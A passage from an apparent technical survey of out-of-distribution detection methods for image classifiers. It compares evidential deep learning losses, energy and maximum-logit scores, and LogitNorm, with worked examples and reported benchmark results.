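Audun Jøsang's subjective logic builds on this theory. In *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, an "opinion" formally represents one person's belief. It also contains a base rate, which *Belief Calculus* describes as the belief held before any evidence arrives. In *Subjective Logic* (2016), Jøsang gives an example for a yes-or-no question, with belief 0.4, disbelief 0.2, uncertainty 0.4 and base rate 0.9. The base rate determines how much of the uncertainty goes to "yes", so the projected probability of "yes" is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76.

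Sensoy and colleagues apply this to a classifier with K classes. They put mass only on single classes and on the full set, and compute it from the evidence:

b_k = e_k / S

u = K / S

Here b_k is the belief in class k, u is the vacuity, and S is the precision alpha_0. The beliefs and the vacuity sum to one.

In their ten-class example, with 40 units of evidence for one class and S = 50, the belief in that class is 40/50 = 0.8 and the vacuity is the remaining 0.2. If every class has a base rate of one tenth, the class also receives a tenth of the vacuity, or 0.02. Its projected probability is then 0.82, the same as its mean under the Dirichlet distribution.

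Vacuity measures only a lack of evidence. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) distinguishes it from dissonance, which is high when an opinion contains strong but conflicting beliefs. A photograph with plenty of evidence for both "cat" and "dog" has low vacuity and high dissonance.

### Three candidate losses

A training label gives the correct class, but not how much evidence the network should find for it. The loss has to determine that indirectly. Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses, where y is the correct class and m_k = alpha_k/S is the mean probability of class k:

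- ln S − ln alpha_y, the cross-entropy of the mean probabilities
- ψ(S) − ψ(alpha_y), the average cross-entropy over lists of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution
- Σ (y_k − m_k)² + Σ m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1), the average squared error over such lists, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others

They chose the squared error because, in their experiments, the other two losses produced excessively high beliefs and were less stable. They left explaining why to future work.

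The squared-error loss is the sum of the error of the mean and the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. For the ten-class example with the correct class favoured, the error is 0.036 and the variance is 0.006. Sensoy and colleagues prove that the error is larger than the variance for every class, and they take this to mean that the loss prioritises fitting the labels. They also prove that the error falls when the correct class gains evidence, and when the wrong class with the most evidence loses some. The variance falls as S grows, so this term rewards greater total evidence.

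A network could still fit the labels by producing large amounts of evidence for every class, as long as the correct class had most of it. The full loss therefore includes a penalty on misleading evidence:

KL(Dir(alpha~) || Dir(1, …, 1))

The parameters alpha~ are the network's own, except that the correct class's parameter is set to 1. The penalty thus ignores evidence for the correct class and pulls all other evidence towards zero. For ten classes, the losses and the penalty take these values:

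| Loss | 40 units for the correct class | No evidence | 40 units for a wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the mean | 0.20 | 2.30 | 3.91 |
| Average cross-entropy | 0.20 | 2.83 | 4.48 |
| Average squared error | 0.04 | 0.98 | 1.64 |
| KL penalty at full weight | 0 | 0 | 13.4 |

With any of the three losses, the loss is lower when the network has no evidence than when it is confidently wrong. The KL penalty makes this difference much larger. The average squared error cannot exceed 2, so at full weight the penalty can easily dominate it. Sensoy and colleagues raise the penalty's weight gradually from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data. Otherwise, the network might converge to zero evidence for images that it misclassifies early but could later learn to classify.

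### Why evidence should shrink on unfamiliar inputs

Sensoy and colleagues explain evidence in terms of patterns. A network trained on digits may learn that a large circle usually means a zero, and produce evidence for "zero" whenever it detects one. If some sixes contain the same circle, training on them reduces that evidence. If there are too few such sixes, reducing the evidence further would raise the loss on the zeros more than it lowered the loss on the sixes, so some misleading evidence would remain. The KL penalty is meant to drive the total evidence towards zero for any image the network cannot classify correctly.

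Applying this to OOD detection is an extrapolation, because the loss is computed only on training images and the proofs about it concern examples whose correct class is known. An unfamiliar image should contain few of the patterns the network has learned to count as evidence, so the total should be small and the constant should dominate, but training does not constrain the evidence on such images. The letter O, for instance, contains a large circle and could produce plenty of evidence for "zero".

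Unlike a prior network, which has an explicit target for the outliers in its training set, an evidential network has no guarantee that evidence will not spread beyond its training data. Later theoretical work also shows that the amount of evidence it learns depends on the regulariser, here the KL penalty.

### The 2018 experiments

Sensoy and colleagues tested the method with LeNet, a small convolutional network, using ReLU to turn its outputs into evidence. They trained it on MNIST digits and tested it on notMNIST, which contains letters. In a harder test, they trained a larger LeNet on five CIFAR-10 classes (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) and tested it on the other five (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer). Some of the unfamiliar classes are close to familiar ones, such as automobile to truck and cat to dog.

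The comparison included an ordinary softmax network, dropout, an ensemble and several Bayesian networks, which learn distributions over their weights. The Dirichlet evidence model lost little accuracy. It scored 99.3% on MNIST, against 99.4% for softmax, and 83% on the five CIFAR-10 classes, against 76% for softmax and 84% for dropout.

To judge OOD detection, they plotted the share of unfamiliar images whose predictive entropy fell below each possible value. Ideally, every unfamiliar image would get a uniform prediction, so the curve would stay at zero until the maximum entropy. The evidential network came closest to this ideal in both tests.

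These curves are weaker evidence than an AUROC would have been. They include only unfamiliar images, so they do not show how well entropy separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. A network that gave every image a uniform prediction would have a perfect curve and an AUROC of 50%. The curves also do not test vacuity. Sensoy and colleagues used entropy for all methods to make the comparison fair, since the other methods had no vacuity. But entropy may favour the evidential network in such a plot, because adding 1 to each class's evidence flattens its predictions, making them exactly uniform when there is no evidence.

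In a separate test on familiar images, the network rejected predictions whose vacuity exceeded a threshold. Its accuracy on the remaining images rose as the threshold fell, reaching 100% on MNIST. This shows that vacuity can identify likely mistakes, which is a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs.

One illustration came closer to testing a gradual change in familiarity by rotating an image of the digit 1 through 180 degrees. The softmax network classified it with high probability as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. However, this was only one image, and every rotated version was still a 1.

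### How large should the constant be?

The original method sets the prior weight to K, but subjective logic does not require this. Jøsang uses a prior weight of 2 for a question with two answers, which equals K in that case but does not show what to use for ten classes. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) notes that, given the base rates, opinions correspond one-to-one with Dirichlet distributions for any positive prior weight W, and it treats W as a setting to tune.

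If λ = W/K is each class's share of the prior weight and E is the total evidence, the formulas become:

mean probability of class k = (e_k + λ) / (E + Kλ)

vacuity = Kλ / (E + Kλ)

In the ten-class example, with 40 units of evidence for one class and λ = 1, that class has a mean probability of 0.82 and the vacuity is 0.2. With λ = 0.1, these values are 0.978 and 0.024. With λ = 0, the probability is 1 whether the class has 40 units or one, so the amount of evidence no longer affects it. Chen and colleagues point out that softmax has the same limitation because its class scores are exponentials with no constant added.

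The constant therefore makes the loss depend on the size of the logits. To give the correct class a mean probability of 0.99 with no evidence for the other nine, the network needs 890 units of evidence when λ = 1 and 89 when λ = 0.1. When λ = 0, any positive amount is enough. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change cross-entropy on a softmax output, but it does change the same loss on these mean probabilities when λ is positive.

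The exact value of λ should matter less than whether it is positive. For a fixed network, vacuity falls as E rises for any positive λ, so changing λ after training cannot change the AUROC of vacuity. Changing λ before training can change the AUROC, but the network can largely compensate. Dividing λ by ten has the same effect on the mean probabilities as multiplying all the evidence by ten. A network with exponential evidence can do that by adding ln 10 to every logit, and one with ReLU evidence can do it by multiplying every logit by ten. If the loss depends only on the mean probabilities, λ affects how training proceeds but not which predictions the network could learn.

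λ had a modest effect in experiments. Chen and colleagues found that average AUPR for a CIFAR-10 classifier varied by nearly two points as λ went from 0.02 to 1.3. They used validation data to choose λ, which they set to 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST. In tests with only a few training images per class, the chosen values ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 with no obvious pattern. They acknowledge that more research is needed to learn what determines the best value.

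### Dropping the variance and KL terms

Chen and colleagues also question two parts of the original loss. They argue that the variance term encourages overconfidence by rewarding ever sharper distributions, and that the KL penalty compresses the evidence and can leave familiar images with almost none. Their first method, R-EDL, tunes λ and drops the variance term. Their second, Re-EDL, also drops the KL penalty, leaving only the squared error of the mean probabilities.

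They tested every combination on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a standard image network. The six OOD sets contained house numbers (SVHN), other objects (CIFAR-100), traffic signs, faces, scenes and food. The scores below are the AUPR of vacuity, averaged over the six sets and five runs, with in-distribution images as the positive class:

| λ | Variance term | KL penalty | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original method) | kept | kept | 82.32 |
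| Tuned | kept | kept | 83.75 |
| 1 | dropped | kept | 82.36 |
| 1 | kept | dropped | 84.50 |
| Tuned (R-EDL) | dropped | kept | 83.73 |
| Tuned | kept | dropped | 84.48 |
| 1 | dropped | dropped | 85.12 |
| Tuned (Re-EDL) | dropped | dropped | 85.46 |

Dropping the KL penalty helped most, adding 2.18 points to the original method. Tuning λ added 1.43 points with both other terms in place, but only 0.34 with both removed, which is less than the variation between runs. Using K as the constant was therefore not the original method's main problem.

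AUPR depends on the mix of images in each test, so its average over six sets is hard to interpret. For faces, Re-EDL had an AUPR of 89.7 but an AUROC of only 73.3. AUROC also improved overall from the original method to Re-EDL, though unevenly. For vacuity, it rose from 85.0 to 92.2 on house numbers and from 84.4 to 86.7 on CIFAR-100, but only from 72.6 to 73.3 on faces.

The same results cast doubt on whether vacuity adds anything in the original method. On all six OOD sets, vacuity's AUROC differed by less than 0.1 from that of the largest mean probability. The KL penalty probably explains this. If it removes nearly all evidence for every class but one, the largest mean probability is (E + 1)/(E + K), which rises with the total evidence and so ranks inputs the same way as vacuity. The network then cannot represent an image as familiar but ambiguous, with strong evidence for two classes.

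Without the KL penalty, the two scores diverged. For Re-EDL, vacuity had an AUROC of 92.2 on house numbers, compared with 89.7 for the largest mean probability. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 86.7 and 85.1. On faces, vacuity was slightly worse.

The weight of the KL penalty also matters. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues held it constant instead of raising it gradually during training. With the rest of the original loss in place, a weight of 0.001 gave an AUPR of 84.8, slightly better than no penalty, and a weight of 0.01 lowered it to 82.8. Classification accuracy fell from 90.2% to 75.0% at a weight of 1, and to 32.5% at about 5. Sensoy and colleagues' gradual increase seems necessary at full weight, since the annealed version reached 88.5% accuracy.

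The penalty has some benefits. Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 test images and measured how well vacuity detected the noisy images. With a noise standard deviation of 0.2, R-EDL, which keeps the penalty, had an AUPR of 93.5, compared with 89.8 for Re-EDL. Results were mixed when training data were scarce. In tests on five classes of ImageNet photographs, with birds as the OOD inputs, R-EDL was 0.9 points better with five training images per class, and Re-EDL was 0.5 points better with twenty.

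### Choosing the evidence function

Softplus grows almost linearly for large logits, while an exponential magnifies small differences. Chen and colleagues argue that exponentials turn varied logits into nearly one-hot predictions, where one class has almost all the probability, and that ReLU discards information by setting every negative logit to zero. They expect functions like softplus to preserve more of the useful information in the logits' magnitudes.

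To separate the effect of the constant from that of the evidence function, they trained four CIFAR-10 classifiers with squared error:

| Class scores | Constant | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | none | 81.30 |
| Softplus | none | 83.48 |
| Exponential | added | 82.39 |
| Softplus | added | 85.46 |

Adding the constant gained 1.09 points with exponentials and 1.98 with softplus. Switching from exponentials to softplus gained more, 2.18 points without the constant and 3.07 with it. This complicates the case for weighing evidence against a constant, because more than half of the improvement over softmax came from switching to softplus, which does not need a constant.

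Vacuity is zero for every input when λ = 0, so the two rows without a constant must have used a different score. Part of the gain from adding the constant may therefore come from the change of score. When Chen and colleagues scored the full softplus model by its largest mean probability instead of vacuity, its average AUPR was 84.4. By that comparison, the constant adds about 0.9 points through training, and scoring by vacuity adds another point.

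ReLU did worst among the evidence functions, with an AUPR of 81.8 and an accuracy of 83.6% that varied by six points between runs. Chen and colleagues say this comparison used λ = 1 throughout, but the softplus result matches the one they report for λ = 0.8 exactly. Their ablation gives 85.1 for softplus with λ = 1, so the ranking does not change.

### Weighting errors by Fisher information

In *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2023) keep the prior weight at K and change the squared error. Their motivation is images that fit several labels. If a photograph shows both a dog and a cat but is labelled only "dog", the original loss penalises all evidence for "cat", so the network learns to underestimate the evidence in ambiguous images.

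The I-EDL method multiplies each class's part of the loss by ψ′(alpha_k), where ψ′ is the trigamma function, the derivative of ψ. This multiplier comes from the Fisher information, which measures how much information a draw from the Dirichlet distribution gives about its parameters. It is 1.64 for a class with no evidence and 0.025 for one with 40 units, so the loss penalizes strong evidence for an incorrect class less than it would without the multiplier. I-EDL keeps the KL penalty and adds a term, based on the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, that discourages excessive evidence overall.

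Deng and colleagues report that, for a CIFAR-10 classifier scored by precision, AUPR rose from 79.1 to 83.0 on house numbers and from 84.2 to 84.8 on CIFAR-100. The gains were larger with five classes of ImageNet photographs and five training images per class, where AUPR against bird photographs rose from 76.5 to 82.5. In that setting, the multiplier alone reached 81.8 and the determinant term alone reached 79.7.

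The CIFAR-10 improvement may be partly due to a weak baseline. The original method classified only 83.6% of images correctly in their experiments, but 88.5% in those of Chen and colleagues. There, I-EDL still scored higher than the original method on house numbers (85.0 against 82.3), but slightly lower on average over all six OOD sets (82.0 against 82.3).

### When zero evidence stops learning

All these variants share a problem with training images that receive almost no evidence. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, show that such images have almost no influence on the network, even when their labels are correct. The influence of an image on a logit is the product of two derivatives:

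∂L/∂z_k = ∂L/∂e_k × ∂e_k/∂z_k

The second factor is the slope of the evidence function. For ReLU, it is zero when the logit is negative. For softplus it is 1/(1 + exp(−z_k)), and for exponential evidence it is exp(z_k). Both of these slopes approach zero as the evidence does, and the first factor does not grow to compensate. At a logit of −5, both are about 0.007. A softmax network trained with cross-entropy does not have this problem, because its gradient for the correct class is close to −1 when that class has a low probability.

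This is awkward for the method because zero evidence also represents "I do not know". The KL penalty pushes images with misleading evidence towards zero evidence, where they barely affect training, so the network may never learn them. Similar images would then look unfamiliar at test time, even though the training set contained many of them.

Pandey and colleagues demonstrate the problem with four MNIST digits. A softmax network quickly learned all four, but an evidential network with ReLU and squared error learned only two. The other two fell to zero evidence and stayed there throughout the 100 training steps. The test used no KL penalty, so the evidence function was enough to cause the problem. On CIFAR-100, the same combination of ReLU and squared error reached only about 36% accuracy, nearly 40 points below softmax.

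They also prove that exponential evidence gives larger gradients than softplus when all logits are negative, but the advantage is small. The slope of exponential evidence is 1 + exp(z_k) times that of softplus. This factor is at most 2 for negative logits and approaches 1 as the evidence vanishes, which is where the problem is worst. On CIFAR-100, exponential evidence reached 75.8% accuracy, softplus 75.6%, and ReLU 55.5%.

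Their remedy adds a term that applies only when the correct class has a negative logit:

L_cor = −vacuity × z_y

Vacuity acts as a fixed weight here, so the term contributes a gradient of −vacuity to the correct class's logit. This gradient is −1 when there is no evidence and shrinks toward zero as evidence accumulates. If all ten logits are −5 and evidence is the exponential of the logit, the cross-entropy of the mean gives the correct logit a gradient of about −0.006, while the new term gives −0.99, about 165 times as large.

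The remedy made little difference when there was plenty of training data and a suitable evidence function. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 75.8% to 76.0% with exponential evidence. Chen and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method on CIFAR-10 and found an average OOD detection AUPR of 82.6, compared with 82.3 for the original evidential method.

The difference was much larger when training data were scarce. Pandey and colleagues adapted a large pretrained image network to CIFAR-100 using five training images for each of the hundred classes. With exponential evidence and a KL weight of 1, the new term raised accuracy from 49.1% to 77.0%, and from 37.5% to 46.5% with one image per class. ReLU networks stayed at 1% in both cases, which is no better than guessing.

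For OOD detection, they tested these networks on house numbers from SVHN. With five images per class and a KL weight of 1, the new term raised AUROC from 0.633 to 0.882, a large gain that shrank when the KL weight was 100. The detection score was 1 minus the largest mean probability, so the experiment does not test vacuity directly. The network with the new term was also a much better classifier, and a softmax network with the same increase in accuracy might have improved at detection too. The result therefore shows that the zero-evidence problem can badly impair an evidential detector, but not that fixing it makes evidence a better signal than softmax probabilities.

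Pandey and colleagues also found a benefit of the KL penalty that AUPR does not measure. Without the penalty, their CIFAR-100 network had low vacuity on all test images, including those it got wrong. This need not affect AUPR or AUROC, which depend only on ranking, but it matters to someone who wants to read a vacuity of 0.2 as "one fifth unknown", as the belief-mass formulas suggest. The penalty spreads vacuity over a usable range, although it also makes vacuity a worse ranking score in most of Chen and colleagues' tests.

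## The case for reading magnitude from an ordinary classifier

Prior networks and evidential networks replace the usual cross-entropy loss, but other researchers keep it and change only the score. In their view, an ordinary classifier already produces larger logits for familiar inputs, so a detector can use the size of the logits without retraining. They still have to answer Malinin and Gales's objection that cross-entropy leaves that size undetermined.

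### Energy and the maximum logit

Liu and colleagues took their score from energy-based models, which assign each input a single number that is low for likely inputs and high for unlikely ones. For a classifier, they define it as

E(x) = −T × ln Σ exp(z_k/T)

where T is a temperature, which they set to 1. The log-sum-exp score is then −E(x). It has no parameters to fit and works on any trained classifier. It is also related to the maximum softmax probability:

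ln MSP = z_max − ln Σ exp(z_k)

Here z_max is the largest logit. Liu and colleagues argue that both terms on the right tend to be larger for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the signal.

They compared MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 classifier and six OOD datasets. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images, MSP also accepted 51.0% of the OOD images on average, while energy accepted 33.0%. Average AUROC improved much less, from 90.9 to 91.9. On house numbers and textures, MSP had the higher AUROC, although energy accepted fewer OOD images at the 95% threshold. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, switching from MSP to energy reduced the share of accepted OOD images from 80.4% to 73.6% and raised AUROC from 75.5 to 79.6.

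A simpler score is the largest logit. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes, and a photograph of a dog gets a logit of 12 for each of five similar breeds and 0 for everything else. Its MSP is 0.20. An unfamiliar image with one logit of 8 and 999 of 0 has an MSP of 0.75, so MSP wrongly gives the unfamiliar image the higher score. The maximum logit (12 against 8) and log-sum-exp (13.6 against 8.3) both score the dog higher.

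The experiments used a standard image network, ResNet-50, trained on either ImageNet objects or Places365 scenes. Some of the AUROCs were:

| Training data | OOD test set | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Textures | 80 | 87 |
| ImageNet | LSUN scenes | 75 | 77 |
| ImageNet | Places365 scenes | 79 | 83 |
| Places365 | Computer-generated blobs | 72 | 98 |
| Places365 | Textures | 65 | 79 |
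| Places365 | Scenes from other classes | 61 | 64 |

For the Places365 classifier, the average over five test sets rose from 76.0 to 85.8, but much of that gain came from the synthetic blobs. On the hardest test, scenes from classes missing from the training data, the gain was only three points. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the two scores were almost equal, at 90.08 and 90.22, which fits the explanation that MSP works less well when a classifier has many similar classes.

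The maximum logit also works for classifiers that can assign several labels to an image, which apply a sigmoid to each logit separately instead of a softmax to all of them. On two multi-label datasets, Hendrycks and colleagues report AUROCs of 90.9 and 90.3 for the maximum logit, compared with 47.9 and 55.5 for the average logit. These results are weaker support for reading magnitude from a softmax classifier, because a sigmoid loss, unlike a softmax loss, changes when all the logits shift by the same amount and so determines the size of each one.

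Training the energy directly detects OOD images better than reading it from an ordinary classifier, so the main advantage of the untrained score is that it needs no outliers. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers with a penalty on training images whose energy was too high and on outliers whose energy was too low. The share of OOD images accepted fell from 33.0% to 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure, using the same outliers, accepted 8.5% and 58.1%.

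### One ranking under three names

Precision, vacuity and log-sum-exp come from different theories, but they can be the same detector. Take one network with a fixed number of classes K, and let A(x) = Σ exp(z_k(x)). A prior network uses alpha_k = exp(z_k), and an evidential network with exponential evidence uses alpha_k = exp(z_k) + 1. The three scores are

precision = A(x)

log-sum-exp = ln A(x)

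vacuity = K / (K + A(x))

The logarithm is increasing, and K/(K + A) falls as A rises. If A(x) is larger than A(x′), then x has higher precision, higher log-sum-exp and lower vacuity, so all three scores rank x as more familiar. If A(x) and A(x′) are equal, all three scores tie. The three scores therefore rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC, AUPR and FPR95.

The proof needs exponential evidence. Two sets of logits are enough to show that it fails for softplus and ReLU:

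| Logits | Sum of exp(z_k) | Vacuity, exponential | Vacuity, softplus | Vacuity, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | 56.6 | 0.050 | 0.357 | 0.429 |
| (3, 3, 0) | 41.2 | 0.068 | 0.306 | 0.333 |

Exponential evidence makes (4, 0, 0) look more familiar than (3, 3, 0), while softplus and ReLU reverse the order. The largest logit dominates a sum of exponentials. ReLU adds up the positive logits, and softplus does nearly the same when they are large, so with either one, several moderate logits can outweigh one high logit. Softplus comes close to the exponential only when all the logits are very negative.

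Changing the temperature can also change how inputs rank. At T = 1, the negative energy (the log-sum-exp of the logits) is 4.04 for logits (4, 0, 0) and 4.50 for (3.8, 3.8, 0). At T = 0.1, the values are 4.00 and 3.87, so the order reverses. As T approaches zero, the negative energy approaches the maximum logit. Higher temperatures weight the logits more equally, and Liu and colleagues found that raising T above 1 made detection worse.

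### The sum as a density

The same sum has a third interpretation. Elflein (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, a master's thesis, connects prior networks with the joint energy-based model that Grathwohl and colleagues proposed in 2019. That model treats the exponentiated logits as a joint distribution over inputs and classes:

p(x, y) = exp(z_y(x)) / Z

Adding up the classes gives a density for the input alone:

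p(x) = A(x) / Z

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives the ordinary softmax probability of class y, so one set of logits defines both a classifier and a density. The constant Z, the integral of A(x) over all possible inputs, is the same for every input, so a detector can rank inputs by density without computing Z. On this reading, an input has high precision exactly when it has high density.

However, cross-entropy training fits only the softmax part. Adding any function c(x) to all the logits leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies the density at x by exp(c(x)). Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained p(x) as well, which requires generating artificial inputs during training to estimate the effect of Z. An ordinary classifier may not define a density at all, because Z can be infinite if the sum of exponentiated logits grows with distance from the training data. Elflein found such growth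 on a toy dataset.

The density reading also poorly explains why the energy score works. Liu and colleagues compared the density of a joint energy-based model with the energy of an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. With house numbers as the OOD inputs, the AUROC was 0.67 for the density and 0.91 for the energy. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD inputs, it was 0.67 and 0.87. The density was thus a much worse score, even though the joint model was trained to fit it. The joint model's softmax score reached 0.89 and 0.87, close to the ordinary classifier's energy.

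Density corresponds only to the precision of the Dirichlet distribution, and scores that depend on its shape can give different results. Elflein built a hybrid network that combines a Dirichlet output with density training. One version, trained on clothing images, detected Japanese characters with an AUPR of 94.2 using differential entropy but 79.9 using density.

### What weight decay does to the offset

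Most classifiers are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This fixes the offset, which cross-entropy alone leaves free, as Malinin and Gales object.

The last layer of a typical classifier computes each logit from a feature vector h(x), the output of the layer before:

z_k = w_k · h(x) + b_k

Here w_k is the weight vector for class k and b_k is its bias. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to z_k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the softmax probability and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the probabilities and the labels sum to one, so these gradients sum to zero across the classes. The gradient for w_k is (p_k − y_k) h(x), so the gradients for the weight vectors also sum to zero. Gradient descent on the loss can move individual weight vectors, but it cannot move their mean, w̄. Only weight decay acts on the mean:

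w̄ ← (1 − ηd) w̄

where η is the learning rate and d is the decay rate. The mean weight vector therefore shrinks exponentially towards zero.

With common settings, the mean shrinks quickly. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained on 50,000 CIFAR images in batches of 128, with a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. Momentum multiplies each gradient's total effect by about ten, so the mean shrinks by about 0.05% per step. The first 80 passes through the data take about 31,000 steps, which reduce the mean to about one six-millionth of its starting length.

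The sum of the logits is K(w̄ · h(x) + b̄), where b̄ is the mean bias. Once w̄ is close to zero, the sum is nearly the same for every input. The mean bias stays at its starting value if weight decay does not apply to the biases, and shrinks to zero if it does. When the mean bias is also zero, the logits for each input average nearly zero, so the network cannot raise or lower them all together.

The derivation holds for gradient descent with or without momentum. Adam, which rescales the gradient of each weight separately, can move the mean during training. But if the training objective is cross-entropy plus a penalty on squared weights, the mean is zero at any minimum, regardless of the optimiser. Without this penalty, plain gradient descent leaves the mean at its random starting value, which is usually small because random vectors partly cancel when averaged. The derivation does not cover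 losses that depend on the offset, such as evidential losses or the sigmoid terms of Nandy and colleagues.

### Magnitude becomes spread

If the logits average zero, the length of the logit vector measures their spread: it equals √K times their standard deviation, where K is the number of classes. The zero average also means that large positive logits for some classes require negative logits for others.

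This puts a ceiling on vacuity. The average of several exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of their average, so

Σ exp(z_k) ≥ K × exp(0) = K

With exponential evidence, vacuity is K/(K + Σ exp(z_k)). If an ordinary classifier's logits sum to zero, vacuity is at most one half, and it equals one half only when every logit is zero. It therefore never gets near 1, however strange the input. This does not affect how inputs are ranked, but vacuity can no longer be interpreted as the share of belief that is unassigned.

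Logits that don't average zero, such as (5, 5, 5) and (1, −4, −4), also become impossible. An ordinary classifier of this kind can give three classes equal probability only with the logits (0, 0, 0), so it cannot distinguish an input that strongly resembles every class from one that resembles none. Making that distinction was one of the main reasons for using a Dirichlet distribution.

It can still represent ambiguity between a few classes. If a ten-class network outputs logits of 8 for two classes and −2 for the other eight, MSP is 0.50, which looks suspicious, but log-sum-exp is 8.7, far above its minimum of 2.3.

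A zero average also means that softmax no longer discards anything. The logits can be recovered from the probabilities by taking logarithms and subtracting the mean, and log-sum-exp becomes

ln Σ exp(z_k) = −(1/K) Σ ln p_k

Outlier exposure minimises the right-hand side on outliers. In such a network, making the softmax output uniform on an outlier also minimises the outlier's log-sum-exp. The softmax output therefore contains the information that energy adds to MSP, mostly in the very small probabilities that MSP ignores.

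With two classes, energy adds nothing. The logits are a and −a, and both MSP and log-sum-exp rise with the size of a, so they give the same ranking. With three or more classes, they can disagree even though the offset is fixed:

| Logits | MSP | Log-sum-exp | Smallest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3, −9) | 0.953 | 6.05 | 0.0000003 |
| (4, −2, −2) | 0.995 | 4.00 | 0.0025 |

MSP ranks (4, −2, −2) as more familiar because its top logit has a larger lead over the second. Log-sum-exp ranks (6, 3, −9) as more familiar because its top logit is further above the average. Whether a detector should use the lead or the height above the average depends on why real inputs differ, which we can't determine from algebra.

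### Why familiar inputs might get larger logits

Without the bias term, each logit is the product of the length of the class's weight vector, the length of the feature vector h(x), and the cosine of the angle between them. Lengthening the feature vector without changing its direction therefore scales all the logits by the same factor. If familiar inputs have longer feature vectors, they will also have more widely spread logits.

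*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that logit-based detectors succeed because they detect the absence of familiar features rather than novelty itself. A classifier learns features that help it tell its training classes apart, such as fur, wheels or wings, and an object from a new class usually activates fewer of them. As support, the paper reviews earlier findings, including that feature vectors are shorter for novel classes, and reports new experiments.

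Training provides a second, partial reason. A small step of gradient descent on the logits themselves changes log-sum-exp by an amount proportional to

p_y − Σ p_k²

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. This is never negative for a correctly classified example, because Σ p_k² cannot exceed the largest probability. For probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), it is 0.085 if the first class is correct and −0.765 if the second is. Liu and colleagues' claim that cross-entropy lowers the energy of training data is thus true of the examples that a network already gets right, at least when the logits can move freely. In a real network, the same weights produce the logits of every input, so the effect can spread to unfamiliar inputs as well.

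If the familiarity hypothesis is correct, detectors should fail in two situations. Dietterich and Guyer describe the first, in which an image contains both a new object and a familiar one. The familiar object activates enough features to give a high score, so the detector misses the new one. The second occurs when a new class closely resembles a known one. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this the "familiarity trap" because classifiers tend to confuse such classes with known ones at high confidence. For example, a new breed of dog has fur, ears and a muzzle, so its feature vector may be as long as a known breed's.

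The maximum-logit results fit this pattern. On the Places365 classifier, maximum logit beat MSP by 26 points on synthetic blobs, which have little in common with scenes, and by 3 points on scenes from new classes. This is only a rough check, because it compares two scores and does not measure the features themselves.

### Removing magnitude from the loss

Wei and colleagues draw the opposite practical conclusion about magnitude. Once a network classifies a training image correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy by scaling up its logits. The researchers found that the average length of the logit vector kept growing during training, both for CIFAR-10 images and for house numbers that the network never trained on. By the end, both kinds of image tended to have top probabilities near 1.

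Their method, LogitNorm, removes the benefit of larger logits by dividing the logit vector by its own length, ||z||, before computing the loss:

L = −ln [exp(z_y/(τ||z||)) / Σ exp(z_k/(τ||z||))]

Multiplying all the logits by a positive number now leaves the loss unchanged, so the network can reduce the loss only by changing the direction of the logit vector. The normalised vector has length 1/τ, where τ is a constant. τ has to be small because, with ten classes and τ = 1, the loss cannot fall below 0.797 even for a perfect prediction. Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which makes the length 25 and the minimum loss practically zero.

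They averaged results over six OOD datasets and five training runs. FPR95 here is the share of OOD images accepted:

| Training and score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 49.5 | 91.6 | 79.8 | 75.1 |
| Cross-entropy, energy | 26.8 | 93.1 | 70.9 | 81.5 |
| LogitNorm, MSP | 15.7 | 96.9 | 58.4 | 85.8 |
| LogitNorm, energy | 19.1 | 96.1 | 65.5 | 84.8 |

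Energy beat MSP when the network was trained with cross-entropy. LogitNorm reversed that order, and both of its scores beat both scores from the cross-entropy network. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 94.7% with either loss. The energy scores for LogitNorm used temperatures of 0.1 and 0.01 instead of 1, which brings them close to the maximum logit.

These results are compatible with using magnitude, because the scores come from the logits before normalisation, and the length of those logits still varies from input to input. For the cross-entropy network, the average length was 12.80 on familiar images (CIFAR-10) and 10.91 on unfamiliar ones (house numbers). For LogitNorm, it was 1.48 and 0.49. The ratio of familiar to unfamiliar length rose from 1.2 to 3.0, even though the loss no longer rewarded length.

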